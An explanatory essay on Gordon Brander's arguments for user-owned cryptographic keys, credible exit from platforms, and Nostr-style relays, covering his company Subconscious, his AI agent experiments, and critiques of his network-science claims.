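# Gordon Brander on AI agents, open protocols and platform power

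## Gordon Brander's work and the technical ideas it rests on

Gordon Brander, a software designer and startup founder, argues that whoever holds a network's cryptographic keys controls it, so users should hold their own. In April 2026, he applied this idea in his newsletter *Squishy Computer* to AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone. He wrote that if every agent signed its messages with a key, agents belonging to strangers could deal with one another over a simple open protocol.

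Brander's background is in web browsers. According to Fission's podcast *EP05 Subconscious Building a Second Brain*, he had worked on Google Chrome, on Mozilla's browser engine Servo and its phone system Firefox OS, and on virtual-world projects at Google Daydream. He still sees the internet and the web as models of good software, because anyone can build on them and nobody planned what people would make of them. When his company Subconscious closed in 2024, he said the question that motivated him was "how can we build more things like the internet?"

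### Keys, signatures, hashes and protocols

Suppose that Ana wants to publish a one-word note, "hello", and Ben wants to be sure that it comes from her. Ana's computer first generates a key pair, which is a pair of linked numbers. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign the note, her software runs a calculation on the note and the private key, and the result is a third number, the signature. Ben's software then takes the note, the signature and Ana's public key and runs a check. In symbols, with private key $sk$, public key $pk$ and message $m$:

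$$s = \text{Sign}(sk, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(pk, m, s) = \text{true}$$

The check fails if anyone has altered the note or if the signature came from a different private key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a private key from the matching public key, so Ben can rely on the result without asking a company to vouch for it. He still has to confirm some other way that the public key is Ana's, for example by getting it from her in person.

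A hash function turns any file into a fixed-length number that identifies the file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital gives one that begins 185f8db3. Because changing the file changes the hash, the hash can be used as the file's address. Ben can ask for the file with a given hash and accept it from any computer on a network, because he can compute the hash of whatever arrives and throw the file away if the hashes don't match.

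Now suppose that Ana posts her note on a platform, a service on which one company holds the users' accounts, data and keys and sets the terms of access. Ben sees Ana's name beside the note because the company's database puts it there, and the company can close her account. An open protocol is a public set of rules for exchanging messages that anyone may implement without permission. Email works this way, so people who use different programs and providers can still write to each other. But openness alone doesn't give users control, because Ana's email provider still holds her mailbox and can shut her out of it. Brander wants open rules and wants users to hold their own keys, and he spent several years trying to build a product that offered both.

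### Subconscious and Noosphere

Subconscious was a note-taking app built on a protocol called Noosphere. Brander founded the company with Chris Joel, who had worked on performance at Cloudflare and on web standards for Chrome, and they started with the protocol, as Fission recounted in *projects we love subconscious*. They aimed to build a worldwide decentralized knowledge graph. Note-taking programs such as Roam and Obsidian let one person link notes into a web, and Noosphere was to connect those personal webs into a single one that belonged to no company. Brander's pitch in 2021 was something like Roam crossed with something like Twitter.

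Subconscious included AI in its plans early on. When it announced the seed round it raised in 2022 from Blueyard, Betaworks and Protocol Labs, it promised that users would follow both friends and "friendly AI agents". The company planned to charge for some features of its own app while leaving anyone free to write a competing app on the same protocol. Brander called this an unusual bet, which seems fair, since it meant giving up the lock-in that investors in consumer software often count on.

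Noosphere ran on IPFS, a peer-to-peer network that finds files by their hashes instead of by the server they sit on. As the founders explained in Subconscious' *Noosphere, a protocol for thought*, each note was a "memo", an envelope containing descriptive headers, the hash of the note's content and the hash of the previous version. Anyone could trace a note's whole history by following the previous-version hashes backwards, much as programmers do with the version-control system Git.

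Hashes have an awkward property, though. If Ana changes "hello" to "Hello", the hash changes too, and every link to the old hash still leads to the old note. The "sphere" solved this. A sphere was one author's index, signed with that author's key, and it contained two kinds of entry: names of other people, each with a public key beside it, and names of notes, each with a hash beside it. Say that Ben's sphere has an entry for @ana and that Ana's has an entry for /greeting. When Ben follows the link @ana/greeting, the software

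1. looks up @ana in Ben's own sphere and gets her public key,
2. finds the latest sphere that carries a signature from that key,
3. looks up /greeting there and gets the hash of a memo,
4. fetches the memo, and then the note, from any IPFS computer that has a copy.

When Ana edits the note, she signs a new version of her sphere containing the new hash, and Ben's link still works. Her key identifies her across edits, while each hash identifies one exact text. An ordinary web address also has two parts, but the first is a domain name, which leads to whatever server the domain's owner has chosen. In Noosphere the first part led to a key, so Ana could move her notes to other computers without breaking anyone's links. Names were also local, so Ben could call her @ana while somebody else used that name for another Ana, and no central registry had to settle who owned it.

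A full IPFS node would have drained a phone's battery, so each user had a "sphere server" in the cloud that published updates, kept copies of notes, looked up names and synced with the app. The founders described these as boring web servers with some IPFS on top. Brander later favored a similar compromise in Nostr, an open protocol in which users sign messages with their own keys and post them to several ordinary servers.

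They also promised "credible exit", meaning that users could leave with what mattered to them without too much trouble, because a sphere contained every pointer needed to find their data again. But those pointers would work only while some computer kept storing the files, which IPFS does not ensure by itself. For most users, that computer would have been the sphere server. As a second safeguard, the app synced plain files to the user's device, and when the company closed, it told its testers how to export everything as text.

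### Why the company closed

Subconscious got as far as a private beta, two years after work on Noosphere began. It still had to add privacy, encryption and moderation features before it could admit users faster. In May 2024, Brander announced that Subconscious was winding down.

One was timing. Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which began in April 2022, sent people looking for alternatives, and by the summer of 2023 they had several open social networks to choose from. Farcaster had opened its network to anyone, Bluesky had passed two million users, and Meta's Threads was adopting ActivityPub, the protocol behind Mastodon. Subconscious spent those months on what Brander called difficult protocol integration problems. By early 2024, he judged that Farcaster, Bluesky, Nostr and ActivityPub had all found people who wanted them and that his own product had not. He thought such opportunities come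 only when an established ecosystem breaks up, and that this one had passed.

He also decided that he had been building the wrong product. His goal was to amplify intelligence, and in 2021 a shared note-taking tool looked like the best way to do that. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote that someone who wanted help with thinking in 2024 would probably use Claude, and that he was no longer sure people needed notes at all. He wanted to work on personal AI instead, but the company had too little money left and was not set up for it.

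This is a founder's own post-mortem, without usage figures, so it is limited evidence. Even if it is accurate, it barely affects the case for his view about keys. Slow engineering and a collapsing market for note-taking tools would have hurt a company that kept all its users' keys just as badly, and a small private beta could hardly show whether the public wants to hold its own. Brander saw some vindication in the rival protocols, which had mostly ended up with the same ingredients of user-owned keys, decentralized data and ordinary servers. He took the resemblance as a sign of structural forces at work. It is some evidence of that, but weaker than it would otherwise be because people who build open protocols tend to read each other's designs.

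### From protocols to AI agents

In June 2024 Brander renamed the company's newsletter Squishy Computer and turned it into a personal lab notebook. The name refers to software that, like the web, grows and changes as an ecosystem does, without a master plan. Over the following year he published several of the essays that form the basis of his argument about networks, including "Nature's many attempts to evolve a Nostr" (October 2024) and "Cryptography scales trust" (February 2025).

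Squishy Computer's *Deep Future* (October 2025) introduced Brander's next project, an AI agent for scenario planning, a method that the US military and the research institute RAND developed during the Cold War for making plans without predicting the future. The Future of Life Foundation supported the work through its program on AI for human reasoning. A user begins with a question, such as what cancer research will look like in ten years. The agent helps to collect the forces already driving change and rank them by impact and uncertainty. It can then cross two of the most uncertain forces in a grid. For example, crossing public funding (up or down) with AI drug discovery (succeeds or stalls) gives four possible futures. The user then looks for a strategy that works tolerably well in all four, and for early signs of which one is coming.

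Brander wrote that the agent could do several days of analysis in 15 minutes, though not as well as an experienced human facilitator. These are his own judgments of an early prototype, and he reported no trial comparing it with a facilitator.

The same project produced his clearest statement on AI alignment. In "Strategy in four worlds" (January 2026), Brander borrowed the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the possible outcomes and their odds are known, as with a roll of a die, and uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible outcomes. He classed the alignment of artificial general intelligence as uncertainty and added that even the concepts "alignment" and "intelligence" might not be well-posed. He worried that putting numbers on AI outcomes gives a false precision, although he found forecasting highly effective where experts can work out the causes, and he had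 a champion forecaster, Nuño Sempere, as an adviser. One can object that forecasters do put numbers on AI outcomes, and that a careful one sets aside some probability for things nobody has thought of. Brander offers no technical alignment program and does not present signed messages as a way to make an AI system's goals safe.

By February 2026 Brander was building with groups of agents. That month he put Busytown on GitHub. It coordinates several copies of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through a shared list of events in a database. In its documentation, he described a loop of three agents. The first reads a request, writes a plan and posts an event. That event triggers a second agent, which writes the code and posts its own event. A third then reviews the result and either approves it or sends it back to the planner. No agent needs information about the others. The experiment was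 small, and two weeks after he created the repository, it had 23 stars according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Busytown also doesn't use signatures. Each event carries the name of whoever posted it, and the other agents accept that name without checking it. This is reasonable while all the agents run on one person's computer, but it becomes a problem when an event can come from someone else's agent. Brander sketched a protocol for that case two months later.

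In "Dropping to log-level" (7 April 2026), Brander wrote that about five years of exploring decentralized software had taught him which approaches worked. He had found that user-owned keys and data addressed by hash worked, while peer-to-peer networks in which all computers have equal roles looked as if they should work but were a dead end. He had no such understanding of AI. He argued that a model of a system describes the parts that stay fixed, and nothing in AI was staying fixed. In four months his own way of working had gone from code completion to single coding agents, then to several agents side by side, then to "factories" of agents. He estimated that he was working about three times as fast and suspected that ten times was possible. Because AI was changing so quickly, he planned to write fewer essays and keep a log, a dated record of what happened with little theory.

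On 18 April he reported that he was living cheaply outside the United States and working with a cofounder on a factory of agents that would produce software prototypes overnight. Two days later he published "Agents are actors", the post with the agent protocol. It is a theory of how agents ought to cooperate, although he had just sworn off theories about AI. The signing and the keys deserve more trust than the picture of millions of agents trading messages across the internet, because they come from a field he had mapped for five years, whereas he had said AI was moving too fast to map. As of 12 May 2026, his only later newsletter post was a 30 April essay on whether systems have purposes.

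## How platforms gain power over users, and the right to leave

Brander's case against platforms starts with where programs save data. Before the internet, a program ran on its owner's computer and saved files there. Web software, as Brander described in Squishy Computer's *Weird web3 energy* (2021), ran on a company's server and saved everyone's data in the company's database. Each company then had to build its own system for logins, permissions and payments, and browsers put barriers between websites that stopped one from reading another's data. These barriers protect users from theft, but they also leave the company to decide who can access the data, including whether the people who created it can.

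### Why leaving gets expensive

In *Aggregators aren't open-ended* (2021), Brander borrowed the term "aggregator" from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. An industrial monopoly controls supply and overcharges buyers, whereas an aggregator gathers the buyers in one place, so that sellers have to accept its terms. Drivers need Uber, for example, because it has the riders. Brander attributed this power to the almost zero cost of adding a user to a software service and to network effects, in which each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, so a service that gets ahead tends to stay ahead.

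A small calculation, which is an illustration and not Brander's, shows how this traps people. Suppose Ana has $n$ friends on a social network and that reaching each of them there is worth $v$ to her. The posts and photos she would have to abandon are worth $d$, and a rival service is better by $b$. If she moves alone, it is worth her while only if

$$b > nv + d$$

Suppose a user values each of her 50 friends on a platform at 1 and her data there at 20. A rival has to be better by more than 70 for her to switch alone. If all her friends moved with her, it would only have to be better by more than 20. So everyone might stay even if they all prefer the rival. In the Financial Times article *‘Enshittification’ is coming for absolutely everything*, Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, wrote that Facebook users could in theory have all left together, but in practice they had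 a collective action problem.

In the last step, the owner profits from people who find it hard to leave. Brander wrote in Squishy Computer's *The bottleneck shifts to distribution* (2026) that a platform can use its control over demand to "extract outsized taxes from supply". Other critics say this gets worse with time because a growing company has to attract people, but once nearly everyone has joined, extra revenue has to come from existing users. LWN, an open-source software news site, reported a talk that applied this idea to Google, which had 90% of search traffic in 2019 and little room to grow. Citing internal memos from court cases, the speaker argued that Google made its results less accurate so that people would search two or three times and see more ads.

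This is a critic's reading of Google's motives. The example also counts against the hope that the ability to leave will restrain a company, because Google's users were loyal even though people who switch search engines leave behind no friends and very little data.

Brander thought that aggregators also hold back technology. Programmers had built graphical interfaces on top of command lines, and browsers on top of graphical interfaces, and each new layer weakened whoever owned the one below. He used Ashby's law to explain why this stopped. Under this principle from cybernetics, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the system it controls. Software can do almost anything, so a company that wants to stay in control has to limit what others can make with its product. Facebook, for example, lets people post text and video but doesn't let them program a new browser inside it.

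Part of this is out of date, because AI assistants now write and run code for their users. The companies that own the assistants are still in charge, so if OpenAI has an aggregator's power, it must come from something other than keeping users from programming.

### Feudal lords and bad emperors

In *Weird web3 energy*, Brander compared apps to feudal castles whose walls and moats guarded the data their "peasants" produced. Privacy mostly meant choosing which company to trust. He suggested that money had helped end feudalism because it could flow through castle walls, and wondered whether cryptocurrencies might do something similar to platforms. He called this careful speculation and expected much of it to be a bubble.

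He also conceded that without some form of progressive taxation, network effects will concentrate power in any network, even one that starts out decentralized. If so, an open protocol can delay that concentration or move it elsewhere, but preventing it would take something more like a government.

Brander made the political argument in *Credible exit*, which he wrote for Squishy Computer in 2022 as Elon Musk was buying Twitter. He called Twitter's structure feudal because it had no self-government, checks and balances, due process or bill of rights. Whoever owned the company made the rules, and users could only hope the owner would be a benevolent despot.

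The economist Yanis Varoufakis has a better-known version of the comparison. As The Hinternet summarized it, serfs had nowhere else to go, and lords grew rich by owning the land others worked on, as technology companies now own the cloud. The analogy captures the lack of checks on power well, but it is weaker on bondage, because law tied a medieval serf to the land, whereas Ana can close her account in a minute. The value of what she would leave behind keeps her there, and that value can be large or trivial depending on the service.

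By February 2023 Brander had named the political problem in the title of a Squishy Computer post, "Web2 has a bad emperor problem". ("Web2" refers to the generation of websites on which users publish through a company's service.) The term "bad emperor problem" usually refers to imperial China, where an emperor without checks on his power might govern well, but nothing protected his subjects from a bad successor. Twitter's sale fits the pattern, since people who had trusted the old management found that the new owner had all the same powers.

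In *Elon Musk and the Decline of Western Civilization*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama compared platform power to a loaded gun on a table, which Musk had now picked up. His remedy is "middleware", software from other companies that would take over the platform's decisions about what each user sees. Users could then escape the owner's editorial choices without leaving Twitter. But the platform would have to give the middleware access, voluntarily or because a law required it, and Fukuyama thinks the platform's power is now blocking reform.

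### What credible exit means

Brander's own remedy was to make leaving easier. *Credible exit* explains the idea mostly through examples. Squishy Computer's *Freedom to exit* gives the exact definition: "you can take your data and leave, and no one can tell you no". By this definition, users do not own their data if the software can refuse them. Brander also required the exit to be credible. Users gain little from leaving with unreadable files, so they need to take their keys, content and contacts with them, in formats that other programs can open.

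Brander did not present the phrase "credible exit" as his own invention, and said his notes on it began with an exchange he saw on Twitter. The underlying idea is older. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organization that is getting worse and complaining to try to change it. The developers of Bluesky, a social network built on the open AT Protocol, later used "credible exit" to describe their own goal.

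Brander did not expect users to be able to take everything with them when they left an app. Apps change faster than protocols, so a protocol that copied every feature of an app would keep the app from changing. He proposed protecting the data that matters most to an app's purpose, such as contacts for email, images for a photo app and subscriptions for podcasts. He also separated "basic" data, which users make by hand, from "generated" data such as likes, reposts and comments. Generated data is harder to handle because it often involves other people. Facebook made it easy for users to take their list of friends elsewhere until the Cambridge Analytica scandal showed what others could do with such data.

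He listed six dimensions of exit, and an app can offer some without the rest.

| Dimension | What the user gets | Brander's example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | One copy, which goes out of date if the user keeps using the app | Archives that companies provide under EU data law |
| Sync, or repeated export and import | A copy that stays current | An iTunes music library |
| Useful format | Files that other apps can open | The phone's camera roll |
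| Local files | The data itself on the user's device | MP3 files in iTunes |
| Open interface that needs no permission | Several apps working on the same data | None given |
| Open-source app | The app's features as well as the data | Mastodon |

In *Freedom to exit*, Brander could think of only three mechanisms to stop a company from refusing users access to their data. With a decentralized protocol, several independent parties hold the data, so a user refused by one can ask another. With local-first data, the user already has a full copy. The files must be able to merge edits made in different places, or the user's copy will soon conflict with the one on the server. With a legal agreement, a contract or license guarantees access. Brander pointed to open-source licenses and to the consortia that govern web standards, and called the use of such institutions to spread power "something of a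 lost art".

Only the first mechanism requires users to hold their own keys. Brander reasoned that if the user, not the server, controls the keys, nobody can stop the user from asking another party for data. A folder of text files or a good contract also lets Ana leave, without any cryptography. The case for keys is stronger when she wants to keep her readers, because they can check that posts from a new server carry her old signature, which they can't do with a folder of files.

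### Leaving an AI assistant

Suppose, in an example that isn't Brander's, that Ana has used an AI assistant for two years and wants to switch to another company's. The old company holds her conversations, her uploaded files and a "memory", a set of notes about her that the software adds to later conversations. She can typically export the conversations, often as a zip archive full of JSON (a text format meant for programs), the form Brander complained about in *Credible exit*. She can search the archive, but it doesn't contain the model or the software that chose which notes to use and when, so the new assistant won't behave like the old one.

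In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives users a right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format. They can also require the company to send it directly to a rival where that is technically feasible. Regulators take "provided" to cover what users typed and the records of their use, but not what the company inferred about them. A user's messages therefore qualify, but a note such as "worries about money" that the software inferred from them probably doesn't. Users can still ask for a copy of such a note under a separate right of access. The law does not require the rival to import any of the data.

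She can partly get around this by asking the old assistant to write out its notes as plain text and pasting them into the new one, but she has no easy way to check that the notes are complete.

By Brander's test, Ana owns her messages, because the company can't lawfully refuse to hand them over. Whether her exit is credible depends on what she used the assistant for. If she mostly asked for recipes, she loses almost nothing, but if it helped her run a two-year project, its memory may matter most. Her friends don't have to move with her, so in the inequality above $nv$ is close to zero and $d$ is nearly all she would lose by leaving. Better export tools would therefore help her more than they would help someone leaving Facebook.

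That also gives companies a reason to hold on to the memory. Alex Komoroske, who publishes running notes on software strategy, wrote in *Bits and Bobs 11/24/25* (2025) that whoever stores the important state has about ten times more leverage. A company that only answers requests from other firms' software stores none, and he said this was why OpenAI was pushing hard into consumer products. Ana would be better off if she kept the notes in files on her own computer and sent the relevant ones to any model she chose, although she would still depend on some company for the model.

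### When software is abundant

In April 2026, Brander moved his argument from data to attention. He wrote in *The bottleneck shifts to distribution* that coding agents let almost anyone build software, and that the number of new code repositories was growing exponentially but people's attention was not growing with it. His example was an open-source AI memory system that got noticed because the actress Milla Jovovich was behind it. He argued that the surest way to get noticed is through a platform that "owns users", such as Facebook, Google, the App Store or OpenAI. These platforms can make a product a hit or leave it unseen, and can charge accordingly.

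He contrasted this with the early days of Google's ads, when, as he tells it, the economist Hal Varian foresaw this power and designed an auction to use it fairly. In a second-price auction, a bidder who offers \$5 against a rival's \$3 wins and pays \$3, so nobody gains by bidding less than the ad is worth to them. But a platform's owner can end a fair auction at any time, and Brander expected "bad emperors" now in place of policy experts.

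Credible exit offers less help here than it did in 2022. A developer who holds her own keys, code and data may still need OpenAI to show her product to its users, and she can't take those users with her if she leaves. Brander's evidence is also thin. He cites only a surge of new code and one celebrity, Jovovich. Ben Werdmuller discussed the post on his own site under the same title, *The bottleneck shifts to distribution*. He agreed that recognition would be harder to get but objected that Jovovich might have been a real contributor.

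An agent can read a thousand project descriptions without taking up its user's attention. If agents choose software for people, human attention may be less of a bottleneck than Brander expects. Whoever controls the agent, which could be the user or OpenAI, would then have the power to decide which software succeeds.

### Does the ability to leave restrain a platform?

Credible exit lowers $d$, the value of the data Ana abandons, but doesn't by itself keep her connected to her 50 friends. Brander's best examples avoid this problem because other people don't have to move. If Ana changes email providers, she can still write to everyone in her address book, and if she moves her website to a new host, her domain name still leads to it. On an open protocol she can leave a company without leaving the network. This answers the objection well, but only for people already on such a network.

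Businesses can also find it hard to leave a platform. Jones (2026), in *Substack and enshittification*, noted that writers can take their subscriber lists from Substack, the newsletter platform, to a competitor such as Ghost, but they lose the live chats, recommendations and distribution through Substack's app. Writers who rely on these features find it harder to leave each year. Brander publishes *Squishy Computer* on Substack.

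Another objection is that most people never leave. The right to leave may still protect them, because a company that can't tell who is about to go has a reason to treat everyone well. Brander thought this worked for web hosting, where customers can move their domain names freely and hosts have to compete. But most programmers stay on GitHub, even though Git, the system underneath it, works without a central server and lets them leave with all their code. The statistician Cosma Shalizi jokes about this in the title of *Search and Increasing Returns, or, No One Makes You Push to Github* (2026), which argues that computer networks are almost doomed to centralize in practice.

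In Squishy Computer's *Centralization is inevitable*, Brander warned that consolidation often enters through parts that designers regard as outside the system. GitHub is a good example because users can copy the code but not the issue lists, automated tasks or accounts built around it, as he had noted in *Credible exit*. Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint* argues that centralized services won by being convenient, so decentralized ones have to be better to use, not just purer in principle.

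The objection that exit is a poor substitute for a say in how a platform is run seems harder to answer. Brander wrote that Twitter lacked self-government, due process and a bill of rights, but the remedy he then proposed supplies none of them. Users who can move to another platform still have no vote in how either one is run. Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken protest, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

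The central question in *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) is who governs platforms. Monteiro argues that forcing platforms to be neutral prevents the governance that users need, while requiring procedures and reports leaves the platform in charge. Brander is closer to such critics than his emphasis on keys suggests. He counts contracts and consortia among his three mechanisms and says that protocols "can only go so far". He thinks that only something like taxation would stop networks from concentrating, but has not said who would levy the tax.

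### Building alongside

A software "fork" splits an ecosystem by introducing a version that is incompatible with the old one. In *Don't fork the ecosystem* (Squishy Computer, February 2025), Brander wrote that a fork starts from zero, however good the reasons for it, and that recovery takes about a decade. His argument is about programming, but it also applies to leaving a platform. Python 3 fixed real mistakes in the Python language, and the ecosystem needed 12 years to catch up. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, dropped support for the huge library of existing packages and later had to restore it. Brander had made the same mistake with Subtext, a tidier alternative to the Markdown text format, a few months before ChatGPT made Markdown universal.

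Brander was writing about software developers and did not discuss people leaving platforms, so he was not conceding that exit fails. But a group that leaves Facebook for an empty network also loses an ecosystem and starts from zero, even if it keeps a full archive of its old posts.

His advice was to add new layers, let old and new coexist, and allow people to opt in. When someone at Future of Coding (2025), an online community of programmers, objected that smartphones and printed books had broken the systems before them, Konrad Hinsen replied that these too had grown up beside the old system, which then declined. The advice is harder to follow on platforms, because Brander had argued in 2021 that aggregators stop others from building on them. The remaining option is an open network that people can join while keeping their old accounts. Ana could try it without giving up her 50 friends, but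 the platform would lose little of its power until many of them had joined too.

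## Why he prefers relays to federated and peer-to-peer networks

A few companies can come to control an open network, even one that people can join while keeping their old accounts. In *Nature's many attempts to evolve a Nostr* (October 2024), Brander argued that the two usual designs, federation and peer-to-peer, both come to depend on a few large servers. He thinks Nostr arrives at the same structure with less work, and without giving those servers users' keys.

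### Why other designs grow hubs

In a federation, each user belongs to one server and the servers exchange messages. Email, the social network Mastodon and the chat system Matrix all work this way. Brander liked how easy federation is to build, since a Mastodon server is an ordinary web application with a protocol added. But each server still holds its users' accounts, data and keys, so users only get to choose who has power over them.

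He argued that this choice shrinks as the network grows. People prefer servers that already have many connections, small servers crash when traffic spikes, and messages need fewer steps when they pass through hubs. If every server has to communicate with every other, each new server adds work for all of them.

His main example was Carlos Fenollosa, who had run his own email server since 1999. Other servers began to block home internet addresses, so Fenollosa moved to a rented server, but his messages still didn't arrive, and in 2022 he gave up. Brander saw the same thing starting in the Fediverse, the network of Mastodon and other services that use the ActivityPub protocol. Meta's Threads adopted ActivityPub in 2023 and was already more than ten times larger than the rest of the Fediverse, so other servers could do it little harm by cutting it off. Threads is a weaker example than email because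 its total size overstates its weight in the Fediverse. It shares posts there only from users who turn the feature on.

In a peer-to-peer network, users' own devices connect directly and users hold their own keys, which is what Brander wants most. But a laptop drops off the network when its owner closes the lid, and a request may have to pass through several devices to reach its destination. The software also has to merge conflicting versions of the data, because there is no central copy to treat as correct. The file-sharing network Gnutella ran into difficulties at tens of thousands of users, and designers of such systems turned to "superpeers", fast machines that stay online and serve the others. These machines are hubs, which peer-to-peer networks take a lot of hard engineering to avoid.

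Brander concluded from this that every network needs large servers once it is big enough, and that whoever holds the keys controls the data. His solution was to allow large servers but not let them hold the keys.

### The path of one message

Suppose that Ana posts "hello" on Nostr.

1. Her app puts the text into a small record with her public key, the time and the type of message.
2. It hashes the record to get the message's ID and signs the ID with her private key.
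3. It sends the result to several relays, and each relay decides whether to store it.
4. Ben's app asks one of those relays for messages from Ana's public key.
5. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature and discards any duplicates with the same ID.

Without Ana's private key, a relay can't change her post unnoticed or write new ones in her name. It can still refuse her post, delete it or hide it from Ben. He can ask another relay, but may not realize he needs to. *NostrAgent* (2026), which describes a Nostr-based identity system for AI agents, notes that a relay can deny having received a message and nobody can prove otherwise.

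The signature protects Ben only if his app checks it. In *Not in the Prophecies* (2025), Hayato Kimura and colleagues found that two popular Nostr apps, Damus and Iris, had skipped this step.

Brander had worked out the ingredients six months before the relay essay, in a post called "Decentralizability". As Komoroske (2024) summarized the argument in *Bits and Bobs 4/15/22*, developers who decentralize a product from the start make it harder to change and may never make something people want. If they ignore decentralization, they may find it very hard to add later. So Brander looked for the minimum they need at the beginning and settled on immutable data, universal identifiers and user-controlled keys. With all three, he wrote in a passage that Stephen Downes quoted, "you have a fair shot at building first, decentralizing later."

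Immutable data means that nobody edits a message after sending it. If Ana changes her mind, she sends another message, so two relays never hold conflicting versions of the same message. A universal identifier is a name that doesn't depend on where the message is stored. Extracts from the post in *Decentralization*, a set of public notes, list content hashes as one kind. A hash also reveals any edit, so it covers two of the three items on Brander's list, which may be why he could shorten the list by 2026 to user-owned keys and data addressed by hash.

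### Counting the connections

Brander also thought relays would avoid a scaling problem that arises when every server has to connect to every other. With $n$ servers, that takes $n(n-1)$ connections, which is 90 for 10 servers and 999,000 for 1,000. This growth is quadratic, though he called it exponential.

Even the quadratic figure is a worst case, because an email server contacts only the servers its users write to. Lemmer-Webber (2024), in *Re: Re: Bluesky and Decentralization*, put the Fediverse at about 27,000 servers. It works without the roughly 729 million links needed to connect every server to every other.

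Nostr's relays don't need to communicate with each other. Brander expected a user to need at least two relays but fewer than a dozen. If 1,000 users each connect to five relays, that makes 5,000 connections, but this count covers only posting and reading on a user's own relays. Suppose each user also follows 100 people, who may have chosen different relays. The totals below are illustrative and do not come from Brander.

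| How 1,000 users connect | Connections |
|---|---|
| Every user to every other user | 999,000 |
| Each user to five relays | 5,000 |
| Each user to the same ten relays, which carry everyone they follow | 10,000 |
| Each user to five relays of their own and one separate relay for each person they follow | 105,000 |
| Each user to five relays of their own and five separate relays for each person they follow | 505,000 |

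Ben's app can contact a small number of relays only when people use the same ones. If they spread out, as someone worried about concentration might want, the app has to contact 105 relays, or 505 if it checks every copy. Relays do avoid the $n^2$ problem among servers, but part of the reduction in connections comes from the concentration that Brander was trying to make harmless.

Another way to keep the number down is to accept missed messages. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024), the Bluesky team's description of its network, pointed out that two Nostr users can converse only if they share a relay, which makes it unpredictable who will see what. Bluesky competes with Nostr, but Nostr's pseudonymous founder, fiatjaf, had himself written that users must "embrace the inherent chaos". Nostr developers now favor the "outbox model", in which Ana publishes a list of the relays she posts to and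 Ben's app looks for her posts there. This makes following people more reliable, but it also pushes the number toward the bottom of the table.

### Do all networks concentrate?

Brander's case against federation rests on a broad claim from network science. In *Centralization is inevitable* (2022), Squishy Computer listed airline routes, food webs, power grids, banks and the internet as "scale-free" networks. In such a network, the share of nodes with $k$ connections follows a power law:

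$$P(k) \propto k^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2.5$, nodes with 200 connections are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 100, and nodes with 2,000 are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 1,000. Because each doubling reduces the share of nodes by the same factor, some enormous hubs exist. The 2024 essay instead called the distribution "exponential", which would weaken his argument if he meant it literally. In an exponential distribution, each extra connection reduces the share of nodes by the same factor, so giant hubs almost never occur.

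Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the broader claim in "Scale-free networks are rare" (2019), using nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. Only about 4% met their strictest standard. For most of the networks, a log-normal curve, which also has a long tail, fitted at least as well as a power law. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied in "Scale-free networks well done" (2019) that real data is too messy to follow a pure power law. They tested only whether the largest nodes roughly follow one, and by that standard scale-free networks were not rare.

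Brander's 2022 post used a map of the internet to introduce scale-free networks, but whether the internet is scale-free is disputed. *Lessons from "A first-principles approach"* (2019), a retrospective on research into the physical network of routers, called the arguments for a scale-free internet false. It said they ignored the technology, economics and engineering that shape real networks.

Brander's case against federation doesn't depend on a power law, though, because a few email providers can also have most of the users under a log-normal curve. Cosma Shalizi reached a similar conclusion without any claim about curves. In *Search and Increasing Returns, or, No One Makes You Push to Github*, he argued that people gather where they expect to find others, and that search engines strengthen this habit by sending everyone to the same places. On his account, a new favorite can still replace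 an old one quickly. The evidence doesn't, however, support Brander's claim that concentration happens in "all evolving networks".

A participant in *Open brainstorming*, an online discussion of the 2022 post, objected that the post seemed to treat scale-free networks and centralized ones as the same thing. The objection is a good one, since a singer with ten million followers is a hub but can't close anybody's account. Brander's later argument for relays depends on this distinction, because a relay is supposed to be a hub without that sort of power.

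### Hubs inside Nostr

When fiatjaf posted the relay essay on the programmers' forum Hacker News in December 2025, a commenter called EgregiousCube predicted that a successful Nostr would be as oligarchical as Mastodon, with relays in place of home servers. Another commenter replied that anyone unhappy with a relay can publish a new relay list and copy their old notes across. This works better than moving between Mastodon servers because the user's identity doesn't change. But followers' apps still have to find the new list somewhere. If nearly everybody reads through the same two relays, a user banned from both would lose most of her audience even though she kept her account.

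fiatjaf was more worried about a different kind of hub. In *P2Panda and the super-peer curse*, he described services that collect messages from many relays, then sort and filter them and pass the result to a simple app. The app is pleasant to use, but its users have to trust one server again, and that server can censor or mislead them. He saw this pattern in Bluesky and Farcaster, and in Nostr services such as Primal, Ditto and ZBD Social, which he had helped to write. If he expected it to take over completely, he wrote, he would declare Nostr a failed experiment. He doesn't expect that, and wants many specialized relays instead, for search, communities or spam filtering, with apps still able to follow anyone directly.

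Brander describes relays as "dumb, untrusted pipes", but people also want search, recommendations and protection from harassment, and somebody has to run the software that provides them. This is a more serious problem for Brander than large relays are. If the service leaves out some of Ana's posts, Ben can't use her signatures to find out which ones are missing, because a signature only shows that she wrote a post.

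In one of the fullest studies of Nostr, *Exploring the Nostr Ecosystem*, Yiluo Wei and Gareth Tyson examined the network in the second half of 2023 and found it more decentralized than the Fediverse. But many relays were often unavailable, partly because free ones struggled to cover their costs, and storing the same post on many relays created a lot of overhead. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (2025) reported that some relays had begun to charge small fees, mainly to keep out fake accounts. Fees could keep more relays running, although a relay with many paying customers can spread its costs more widely than a small one.

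Keeping copies on several relays protects posts well if the relays fail independently. *NostrAgent* gives the chance of losing a message as $(1-p)^R$, where $p$ is the chance that a relay keeps it and $R$ is the number of relays. With three relays, the risk is one in a million if each is 99% reliable and 8 in 1,000 if each is 80% reliable. The risk could be much higher if the relays rent space from the same hosting company or run out of money in the same year.

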